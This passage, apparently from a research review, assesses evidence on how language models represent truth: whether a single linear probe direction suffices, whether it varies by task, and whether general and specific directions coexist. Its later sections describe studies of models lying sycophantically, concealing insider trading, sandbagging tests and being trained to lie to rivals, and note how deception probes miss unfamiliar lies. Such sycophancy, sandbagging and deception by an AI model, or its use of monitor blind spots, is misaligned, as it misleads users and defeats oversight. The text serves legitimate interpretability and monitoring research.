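| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, nearly every sampled direction controls the answer in cones of up to five dimensions, the most that Yu and colleagues tried. In the two smallest, the success rate falls sharply at two or three dimensions. A single direction already flips almost every answer in all five models, so the extra dimensions add other ways to control the answer without making that control more effective.

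Ablation appears to have small side effects. It changed the replies to 200 unrelated instructions by an average KL divergence of 0.026 to 0.045 in the four models reported, well under the researchers' limit of 0.1. But the search had penalised this kind of change, and the researchers chose instructions unlikely to involve factual disputes. The interventions could still disrupt other yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a film review is positive.

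### Does a cone show several dimensions of truth?

A model could pass these tests with only one truth direction. Suppose activation vectors have two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is always 5. The model adds the two entries and outputs "Yes" if the sum is above 5.

| Intervention | Before | After | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 0) to a false statement | (−1, 5) | (1, 5) | 6 | Yes |
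| Add (0, 2) to a false statement | (−1, 5) | (−1, 7) | 6 | Yes |
| Ablate the first entry of a true statement | (1, 5) | (0, 5) | 5 | No |
| Ablate the second entry of a true statement | (1, 5) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

Every direction between the two axes also passes both tests, so this model has a two-dimensional cone with a switching rate of 100%. Yet the second entry is the same for every statement, so it carries no information about truth. It acts as a general bias toward answering "Yes".

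Something similar may be happening in Gemma-2-9B. The first vector of each of its cones has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means. For all the other vectors, the cosine is zero to within $10^{-8}$. Random directions in this model typically have cosines of magnitude about 0.017, so values this close to zero suggest that the procedure forced these vectors to be perpendicular to the difference of means. Yu and colleagues instead interpret them as additional structure that the difference of means misses. Any vector perpendicular to the difference of means has the same average score on true and false statements. Ablating it at that layer shifts both kinds equally on average, so it can flip answers without changing the difference between their means.

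The tests could not distinguish truth from a readiness to say "Yes", because "Yes" was the correct answer to every true statement. A reversed question, such as "Is this statement false?", would help separate the two. Adding a truth direction to a false statement should then change the answer from "Yes" to "No", whereas adding a readiness to say "Yes" should not. Yu and colleagues tried other answer words, including "true" and "false", and found no significant difference. When they left the output unrestricted, models occasionally replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. The directions are therefore not tied to one English word, but they could still represent agreement rather than truth.

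Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, also give a general reason why effects on behaviour can't identify a unique direction. For small interventions, adding $v$ to an activation vector changes the model's output scores by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ holds the slope of each output score with respect to each entry of the activation vector. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, however different the two vectors are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they added random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector for truthfulness. On average, this changed a text classifier's truthfulness scores for the replies by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The algebra is more convincing than this experiment, since the scores would also match if neither the original nor the altered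 steering vector had much effect.

To show that truth has several dimensions, researchers would have to find directions that carry different information about statements, as $t_G$ and $t_P$ do, or that work independently. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention, and they developed a stricter criterion for independence. Yu and colleagues did not apply such a criterion to truth, and they have not found a meaning for the individual vectors in their cones. They also accept that cones do not prove the representation is nonlinear.

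### When a flat boundary fails

A probe would need a curved boundary if a model stored the quantities that determine a truth value without combining them. Suppose one coordinate is polarity $p$, which is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The other is $\tau p$, where $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones.

| Statement | $p$ | $\tau p$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
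| Chicago is in the United States. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicago is in Canada. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Chicago is not in Canada. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chicago is not in the United States. | −1 | +1 | −1 |

This is the four-point arrangement from the background section, so no line separates true from false. The product of the two coordinates does separate them, because $p \cdot \tau p = \tau$.

If the model also has a coordinate $g\tau$ along $t_G$, a flat boundary works again, with an accuracy that depends on $g$ and the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate, a cut-off along $t_G$ classifies 84% of statements correctly when $g = 0.5$ and 97.7% when $g = 1$. The sign of the product is right about 96% of the time in both cases. A nonlinear probe can therefore be much more accurate than a linear one only if the general truth direction is weak compared with the noise.

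Even a very small model seems to have a $t_G$ long enough for a linear probe to handle negated statements. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete inversion. Along $t_G$, the AUROC on negated statements was 0.954. The axes for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, $t_G$ is about 0.64 times as long as $t_P$.

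Vicidomini also tested a nonlinear score, the angle of the activation vector within a plane. In an earlier version of the work, he had proposed that falsehood rotates the vector within that plane. If so, the angle should separate true from false statements better than the vector's position along one axis. The table compares the AUROCs of the angle, the position, and a logistic regression on the whole activation vector. All the statements are affirmative. CounterFact is the collection of factual assertions that Ravfogel and colleagues used, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

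| Data | One axis | Angle | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.841 |

The angle beat the single axis only on the mixed data, where the full linear probe did far better than either. The single axis fell short because it left out other directions, and a curve within one plane was a poor substitute for them. Vicidomini has withdrawn the rotation idea.

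### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same data

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier was nonlinear. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a rebuilt version, which passes the activation vector at a statement's final token through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. With 4,096-entry activation vectors, this network has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

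Despite the extra capacity, Levinstein and Herrmann found that their rebuilt version still failed on negated statements. The product example suggests why. If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always +1, so $\tau p$ equals $\tau$. Nothing in the data would then teach the network to multiply, because even a flexible probe can learn a curved boundary only from data that require one.

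The best direct comparison is in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), which uses medical exam questions and four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They trained their probes on 400 questions in textbook style, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tested them on 100 other questions in four styles: textbook, patient's language, clinical notes and casual internet English. The linear probe and the 128-unit network read the same layer of the model.

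The network's AUROC was on average 0.037 higher than the linear probe's. Their confidence intervals overlapped in all but one of the 16 combinations of model and style, Llama-3-8B on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear. But the intervals are wide, typically about 0.06 on either side, so a small real gain could easily go undetected in any single combination.

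Some of the network's gain may not come from curvature. The difference of means, which is also linear, beat logistic regression by 0.07 on average on clinical notes. For Llama-3-8B on those notes, the one case where the network clearly won, Mishra and colleagues report a gain of 0.059 for the network and 0.046 for the difference of means, so a better linear direction would have captured most of the improvement.

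These results don't rule out a nonlinear code. With only 800 training examples, a network may fail to find a complicated boundary. The questions were also not designed to vary polarity, which is where, by the product example, a nonlinear boundary should help. The linear probe tended to misclassify correct sentences that contained an explicit negation, and Mishra and colleagues suggest testing whether a separate polarity direction would fix this.

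Other comparisons are less informative. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tests four kinds of probe on the same true and false statements, and reports that logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate and the neural network did worse. A network can represent any boundary that a linear probe can, so its lower accuracy presumably reflects overfitting or poor training.

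*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for nonlinearity. It uses centroids, which are vectors that summarise how a layer's feed-forward network transforms a given input and which depend nonlinearly on the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, difference-of-means probes transferred better to Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets with centroids from layer 12 than with ordinary activations. But these probes had learned to separate likely from unlikely text, so the experiment does not compare a linear truth probe with a nonlinear one.

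There is little direct evidence that truth needs a cone or a nonlinear boundary. It comes mostly from small models and single layers, and it doesn't cover classifiers that use changes across layers. The measured gains from nonlinear probes are small, and no published comparison here shows that simple factual statements need a curved boundary.

Even a large gain would be hard to interpret because, as *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) points out in a study of spatial reasoning, a nonlinear probe may have enough capacity to solve the task itself. In the product example, a model might store polarity and the truth of the un-negated statement without computing the truth of the whole sentence. A network trained on the model's activations could multiply the two and classify every statement correctly. To show that the model has computed the truth value, researchers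 would need further evidence, such as an intervention that moves activations across the curved boundary and changes the model's answers as predicted.

Language models have some features that a single direction cannot describe. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) shows that models represent days of the week around a circle. This is not evidence that truth is such a feature.

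### Can any probe capture all truths?

Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe of any shape can be right about every sentence. The argument follows Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose a probe correctly labels every English sentence TRUE or FALSE. English can describe the probe, so it contains the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." This sentence is false if the probe outputs TRUE and true if it outputs FALSE, so the probe mislabels it either way.

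It is easy to accept that English can describe the probe, as long as "the truth probe" refers to one model, layer, direction and cut-off. But the argument then shows only that this probe gets the sentence wrong. The probe is a fixed calculation that gives the sentence one score, so the sentence is either true or false, and a second probe could classify it correctly because the sentence is about the first one. People have the same limitation, since nobody can correctly answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether "You will answer 'no' to this question" is true. The argument applies equally to linear and nonlinear probes, so it gives no reason to prefer a curved boundary.

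The premise that the probe must label every sentence matters more. A probe that can abstain, such as the one by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, could leave the sentence unlabeled. The sentence would then be false, because its score is not FALSE. The probe would have made no error, but it would be incomplete, because it failed to label a sentence that has a truth value.

Graded scores do not solve the problem. Jansma considers a truth value $v$ between 0 and 1, with negation turning $v$ into $1 - v$. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", then has a consistent value of one half. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent value, because a score below 0.5 would make it true, so it should score 1, and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false, so it should score 0. Restricting the language to statements whose truth varies continuously with the score would avoid this,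 but would exclude exact claims about scores.

Jansma also tested such sentences on a real probe, fitted to 120 labelled sentences in Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 held-out sentences and correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone did not cause an error. Its scores for the paradoxical sentences varied widely. This variation adds little to the argument, because the argument implies an error whatever the score, and a probe trained on 120 examples might give erratic scores for many kinds of unusual sentence.

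The argument doesn't affect probes on ordinary factual statements. Whether Chicago is in Canada doesn't depend on any probe's output, so even a linear probe could in principle be right about every such statement. The limit could matter for a monitor that has to judge a model's claims about that same monitor. Jansma agrees that truth probes can be useful and points out that undecidability has not seriously hindered mathematics.

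## The view that each task or topic has its own truth direction

Truth probes often work on one kind of material and fail on another. One explanation is that a model separates right from wrong along a different direction for each task or topic and has no general truth direction. Azizian and colleagues at Apple made the most detailed case for this view in June 2025. Most of the evidence is about answer correctness, meaning whether the model's own answer is right. Misremembering a fact and getting a sum wrong may have little in common, so separate directions for each task are more plausible for answer correctness than for statement truth.

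### Transfer between seven tasks

Azizian and colleagues used seven sets of questions. Natural Questions and SimpleQA test general knowledge. TriviaQA and SQuAD do too, but include a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K has harder math word problems. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers against reference solutions.

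The researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to each dataset and tested it on all seven. Their main results use activation vectors from the last layer of the Qwen model, which have 3,584 entries, taken at the stop token that ends each answer. They repeated the tests one token earlier, at three quarters of the model's depth, and in the other two models, and got similar results.

Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's answers. The biology and mathematics datasets were isolated. For most pairs of tasks, a probe fitted to one task had a much lower AUROC on the other than a probe fitted to that other task. So the results show groups of related tasks rather than seven unrelated ones.

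The cosine similarities between probes follow the same pattern. Most are below 0.5, but the similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes is above 0.7. The study's title describes the geometries as "orthogonal", which is stronger than these figures support. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, whereas random directions in this space would be almost exactly perpendicular.

Across pairs of tasks, cosine similarity and transfer have a correlation of 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$ implies. That value is consistent with treating the 42 pairs as independent, but they come from only seven probes, and each cosine appears twice.

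Cosine similarity also can't explain why probes may transfer from one task to another but not the other way around. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes predict the outcome of a model's check of its own answer. A probe fitted to MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but the TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI.

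A truth direction can transfer better from one task to another than the other way around. Suppose, for example, that right and wrong answers sit at $\pm(1, 0)$ in one task and $\pm(1, 3)$ in another, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The first task's direction has an AUROC of 0.92 on the second task, because the feature it uses is also present there. The second task's direction has an AUROC of 0.67 on the first task, because it relies mostly on a feature that the first task lacks. The cosine between the two directions is 0.32, which doesn't reflect this asymmetry because cosine is symmetric.

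### Probes that use few entries

Azizian and colleagues then looked at which entries of the activation vector the probes use. They replaced the usual penalty on squared weights with a penalty on their absolute size, $\lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|$. Unlike the squared penalty, this one pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it sets many weights to exactly zero. The entries with non-zero weights are called the probe's support. These sparse probes performed about as well as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of tasks, the supports overlapped by less than 15%, while those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions overlapped by more than 30%.

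Low overlap between the probes' supports is weak evidence for separate truth directions. If several entries carry the same information, the penalty is the same whether the probe spreads its weight over them or puts it all on one. Chance variation in the data can then determine which entries the probe keeps, so probes for the same feature may have different supports. The supports also depend on the coordinate axes, which have no special meaning in the residual stream.

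Whether a 15% overlap is low depends on how many entries each probe keeps. If two probes each used a random quarter of the entries, they would share about 14% of the entries that either one used. The tasks with the greatest overlap are also those whose probes transfer, which is more informative than the 15% figure.

### Clusters by task

Azizian and colleagues plotted the activation vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together. Most tasks formed separate clusters. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA overlapped slightly, while biology and mathematics were clearly apart. Right and wrong answers were much less visibly separated than the tasks were. The researchers take this as further support for the view that truth is represented differently for each task.

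But separate clusters can share a truth direction. Suppose right trivia answers are at (1, 0) and wrong ones are at (−1, 0), so a trivia probe scores answers by their first coordinate. The table shows three possible positions for answers to math questions.

| Arrangement | Right maths answer | Wrong maths answer | Trivia probe's scores | AUROC | Accuracy with a cut-off at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
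| Different centre, same truth direction | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 1 / −1 | 1 | 100% |
| Centre also moved along the truth direction | (6, 10) | (4, 10) | 6 / 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Different centre, different truth direction | (0, 11) | (0, 9) | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

In every row, the centres of the two tasks are at least 10 apart and right and wrong answers only 2 apart. A plot would show two clusters by task in all three cases. In the first two, being right shifts the activation vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the task. Only the third has task-specific truth directions. (The additive model of Bürger and colleagues allows for the first two arrangements, because it gives each topic its own mean.)

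The transfer results distinguish these cases better than the plots do. In the second arrangement, a probe fails only because its cut-off is in the wrong place, and AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. Since Azizian and colleagues measured AUROC within each task, a shift in the centres alone can't explain the failures they found.

### Training on several tasks

A probe fitted to one dataset may pick up quirks that it would not learn from a broader training set. Azizian and colleagues therefore tried several ways of combining tasks and compared each with a probe fitted only to the target task.

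They first trained a probe on the other six tasks together. It did substantially worse than the target task's own probe on every task. They then took the six separate probes and looked for the best weighted sum of their directions,

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots + \alpha_6\theta_6,$$

using labelled answers from the target task to choose the weights. This also fell short of the target task's own probe, even though both had labels from that task. In the third arrangement in the table, no multiple of the trivia direction (1, 0) can separate the maths answers, because they differ only in the second coordinate.

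When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it did slightly worse than the task-specific probes. Adding the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. Perpendicular directions can be added without much interference. In the third arrangement, the sum is (1, 1), which scores trivia answers at 1 and −1 and maths answers at 11 and 9, so it ranks the answers correctly within each task. Azizian and colleagues see the result as confirmation that the directions are nearly perpendicular, although seven identical directions would also add without interfering.

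Their most flexible classifier had 16 small neural networks and a layer that learned which of them to use for each input. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. Even when the researchers used the target task to choose its settings, it did worse than a linear probe trained on that task. A more complex classifier did not solve the problem, at least with six training tasks.

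Training on several datasets helped more in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). There, probes fitted only to TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, which cover science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims. Joint training raised the AUROC on the science questions by 0.31 in Qwen2-7B, 0.42 in Mistral-7B and 0.24 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-2 models gained at most 0.052. How much joint training helps may therefore depend on the model as well as the tasks.

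### Controlling the error rate on a new task

If a probe is unreliable on new tasks, a user could require a higher score before accepting an answer as right. Azizian and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, the method that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used to let their probe abstain. They aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task left out of training. The multi-task version of the method uses a stricter cut-off to allow for differences between tasks.

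| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile over tasks | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal prediction | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The default cut-off accepts about a third of wrong answers on average, but more than two thirds on the worst tasks. The multi-task version controls this error well but rejects about three quarters of the right answers. Azizian and colleagues attribute the loss to truth directions that change between tasks. The second arrangement above would also make a fixed cut-off unreliable, because answers to a new task could all score high or all score low. However, a probe that ranked answers well would not have to reject so many right answers once its cut-off was adjusted for the new task.

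### Science, biology and common misconceptions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared three other kinds of question in five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were science questions from ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions from TruthfulQA.

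They gave the model a question followed by each of several candidate answers, rather than having it generate its own, and scaled every activation vector to length one. For each question, they subtracted the average vector for the wrong answers from the vector for the right one. They averaged these differences over about fifty questions to get a direction. On new questions, they picked the candidate that scored highest along this direction. The best layer was usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

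The highest cosines between the three directions are 0.311, between ARC and biology in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.302, between ARC and TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, none is above 0.10. Alignment between the directions rose with model size in the Qwen models but not in the Llama models.

The table shows how the ARC direction performed on other tasks in the three smallest models. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability per token.

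| Test questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| Physics | +5.3 | −4.6 | −4.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible sentence endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

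A direction learned from science questions helped more with world history than with chemistry or physics, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the results. Armstrong and colleagues propose that models have separate directions for factual correctness, plausible continuations and what they call calibrated truthfulness, which they think TruthfulQA measures.

The biology results are hard to reconcile with the low cosines. In Qwen, the ARC direction improved accuracy by 20.4 points, while the biology direction did not improve it on its own subject. The biology direction raised accuracy by 7.7 points in Gemma and lowered it by 2.7 in Llama. The likely reason is that MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 questions per subject for estimating a direction, and some are borderline.

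Noise in an estimated direction also lowers its cosine with other directions. Suppose the true biology direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the ARC direction, but the estimated biology direction has a cosine of only 0.3 with the true biology direction. If the error is random, the measured cosine between biology and ARC will be about $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. The low cosines between ARC and biology are therefore poor evidence that the two have different directions.

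The TruthfulQA result is more convincing because the models answered 72% to 81% of the questions correctly with TruthfulQA's own direction, compared with about 29% to 40% when they used probabilities. However, the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions rather than ordinary distractors like those in ARC, so the TruthfulQA direction may partly separate unpopular claims from popular ones. HellaSwag is less informative, since even its own direction reduced accuracy in Gemma and Llama.

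Changing the task often changes the format too. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer, though perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. They suspect the direction failed because ARC answers are short phrases, while the model's answers were often full sentences. If so, the result doesn't show whether science and trivia have different truth directions.

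How well probes transfer also varies between models on the same datasets. Kazei fitted correctness probes to three datasets and measured how far each one beat always guessing the more common label. In a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of this advantage when applied to another dataset (15.2 percentage points, down from 18.9). In a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse on average than guessing the more common label. Whether correctness is task-specific may therefore depend on the model, even among small models.

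### Topics within factual statements

The tasks in all of these comparisons differ in format, difficulty and the reasoning they require, as well as in topic. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, by an independent researcher, Vicidomini, studies only short factual statements, in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The statements come in pairs, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair, he subtracts the activation vector of the false statement from that of the true one, and then finds the direction along which the differences are largest overall.

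In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this single axis has an AUROC 0.051 below that of a full linear probe on common facts. The gap is 0.062 on CounterFact, where the model could itself produce only 32% of the sampled facts, and 0.203 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA.

Vicidomini attributes the jump to truth directions that vary with the material, so that no single axis fits all of it well. But a single axis scored only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, close to its 0.638 on the mixture of TruthfulQA and CounterFact. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from TruthfulQA rather than from combining the two datasets.

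He studied topics more directly by dividing CounterFact into 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue, the continent a place is in and the company that makes a product. For each relation, he fitted an axis to 60 pairs of statements. He then calculated the cosine between every pair of axes, giving 528 cosines for each of fourteen models from six families.

The cosines would all be 1 if the relations had the same axis, and near zero with random signs if the axes were unrelated. Vicidomini examined the signs by multiplying the three cosines among each set of three relations. The product is negative when no reversal of the axes could make all three cosines positive. This would happen for half of all triples if the axes were random, and for none if they all clustered around one direction. The observed share ranged from 1.7% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 30.5% in OLMo-2-1B. The axes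 therefore seem to have something in common in every model, but much less in some than in others.

Each model has its own activation space, so researchers compare the pattern of cosines between a model's axes across models, rather than the axes themselves. For example, two models might both have similar axes for mother tongue and official language, and a different one for continent. Vicidomini measured the correlation between the two models' patterns and corrected for noise by dividing it by the highest correlation to expect given that noise. If repeated samples of sentences give patterns that correlate at 0.8 in one model and 0.9 in the other, this ceiling is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85$. He also left out relations where the axis barely separated true from false, which removed 20 of the 33 in OLMo-2-1B.

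All 91 pairs of models had positive corrected correlations, ranging from 0.488 to 0.983 with a mean of 0.798. The mean was 0.861 for pairs from the same family and 0.786 for pairs from different families. This is good evidence that the differences between relations are systematic, because noisy estimates alone would not produce the same pattern in models that different organisations trained on different data.

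The pattern may still reflect the words in the statements as well as their truth. The answers for mother tongue, languages spoken and official language are all names of languages, which could make their axes similar in any model. Vicidomini reports that models do not share a pattern in early layers, where the correlations average 0.027. But he reads activations at the final full stop, and information about the answer reaches that position only as attention layers copy it there, so an early-layer test can't rule out an effect of vocabulary that appears in later layers.

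His other control, taken before the first layer, has a similar weakness. At that stage the full stop has the same vector in every sentence, so the differences between true and false statements are all zero and there is no axis to measure. He reports that all 528 cosines there are exactly 1 and takes this as proof that the layers build the pattern.

All 33 relations involve facts that a model must recall, so they don't test the sharpest division that Azizian and colleagues found, which was between recall and mathematics. Marks and Tegmark's results are evidence against that division for statement truth, since their probes for number comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish translations in larger models. Vicidomini plans to add arithmetic statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4" to his comparison. He predicts that their axis will fit the shared pattern, though less closely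 than the axes for recalled facts, and he would count a perpendicular axis as evidence that the pattern is limited to stored facts.

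## The view that general and specific truth directions coexist

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Zhuofan Josh Ying of Columbia University and three colleagues argue that a model has a range of truth directions, from ones shared by all domains to ones specific to a single domain. A probe fitted to one domain would then pick up a mixture of general and specific directions, and how well it transferred to other domains would depend on that mixture. If so, the studies that found good transfer and those that found poor transfer, such as Azizian and colleagues', may both be correct.

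### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The main datasets cover five types of truth:

- Definitional truths hold by the meaning of words, as in "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical truths are facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical truths follow by inference, as in "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c."
- Fictional truths hold within a story, as in "Peter Pan can fly."
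- Ethical truths are correct verdicts on a described action, either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong."

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for the first four types, about 600 true and 600 false for each, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. The 4,000 ethical items come from an existing benchmark. Gemini made the false claims from true ones by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. "Not" is therefore probably more common in the false claims, and a probe that relied on it would transfer well among the four generated datasets. The ethical items are a better test, because their verdict containing "not" is correct when the action is acceptable. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated claims may have biases and spurious features.

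The first lying dataset concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice science and maths questions, then asked again after a short biography presenting the user as an expert who prefers a particular answer. The model lies sycophantically when it drops its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the user prefers the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest answers by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of questions.

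In the second lying dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection follow. Because the user expects falsehoods, the researchers count the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest, and they call this lying "expectation-inverted". They also used three older benchmarks in which the model itself produces the lies while playing a role, concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test.

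The main experiments use layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where activation vectors have 8,192 entries. Each claim appears as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact.", and the researchers averaged the activation vectors over the reply. The probe is a logistic regression with very light regularisation. The researchers chose this design because it gave the best average transfer among their truth types, so the transfer figures for those types are slightly optimistic. The choice of layer may matter especially, since Poulis and colleagues find that transfer between truth tasks changes from layer to layer.

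True and false items overlap in the top two principal components of these datasets, whereas Marks and Tegmark's curated statements separated there. Truth accounts for less of the variation in the newer, more varied datasets, even though linear probes detect it easily.

### Transfer between the domains

Probes have AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out items from their own domain. A probe fitted to any of the five truth types also works well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. The probes transfer unevenly to the three older benchmarks.

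The same probes have AUROCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and probes built to earlier researchers' designs also fail. Transfer in the other direction is also poor. A probe fitted to sycophantic lies has an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional claims, and one fitted to expectation-inverted lies has an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types.

The 0.28 needs interpretation because factual truth and honesty have opposite labels in the expectation-inverted data. A probe fitted to that data could learn to detect either factually false statements or statements that fit what the prompt asks for, since these are the same statements there. The two groups differ on the five truth types, where the prompt asks for a fact and the statements that fit it are true.

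| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC if it tracks factual truth | AUROC if it tracks what the prompt asks for | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five truth types | Expectation-inverted lies | 0 | 1 | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Five truth types | 0 | 1 | about 0.28 |

Neither probe matches either description. The second is closer to tracking factual truth with the sign reversed, and reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.72. The first may combine both signals about equally, or track something that carries little information in the new setting.

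Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created this ambiguity on purpose. The system prompt gave a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the secret value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The ally-only probe then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. A score far below chance therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the truth. (The prompt states the secret value, so the second probe may only have found a stored copy of the prompt.)

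Joint training also works for the lying datasets. When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all the domains, it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that the model does have a general direction, and that probes transferred poorly because they didn't capture it.

However, the label shared by these domains can't be factual truth. The joint probe has to score false statements above true ones to succeed on the expectation-inverted data, and true statements above false ones elsewhere. A linear probe can't switch its sign depending on the prompt, so the activations must already combine the statement's truth with the context. The joint probe is better described as detecting "honesty", as the researchers' labels define it.

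The joint probe was also trained on every domain in the test, but a monitor may be used on kinds of lies that are missing from its training data. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran a harder test on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open-weight models produced themselves. They trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the average AUROC was about 0.92, excluding a dataset in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions.

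*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends specialised probes instead of one general detector. In its experiments on the same Llama model, the system prompt used to create the training data affected a deception probe's performance more than the layer, the choice of tokens or the training dataset. The best prompt also differed between kinds of deception. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still evade the probe.

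### Sycophancy before and after post-training

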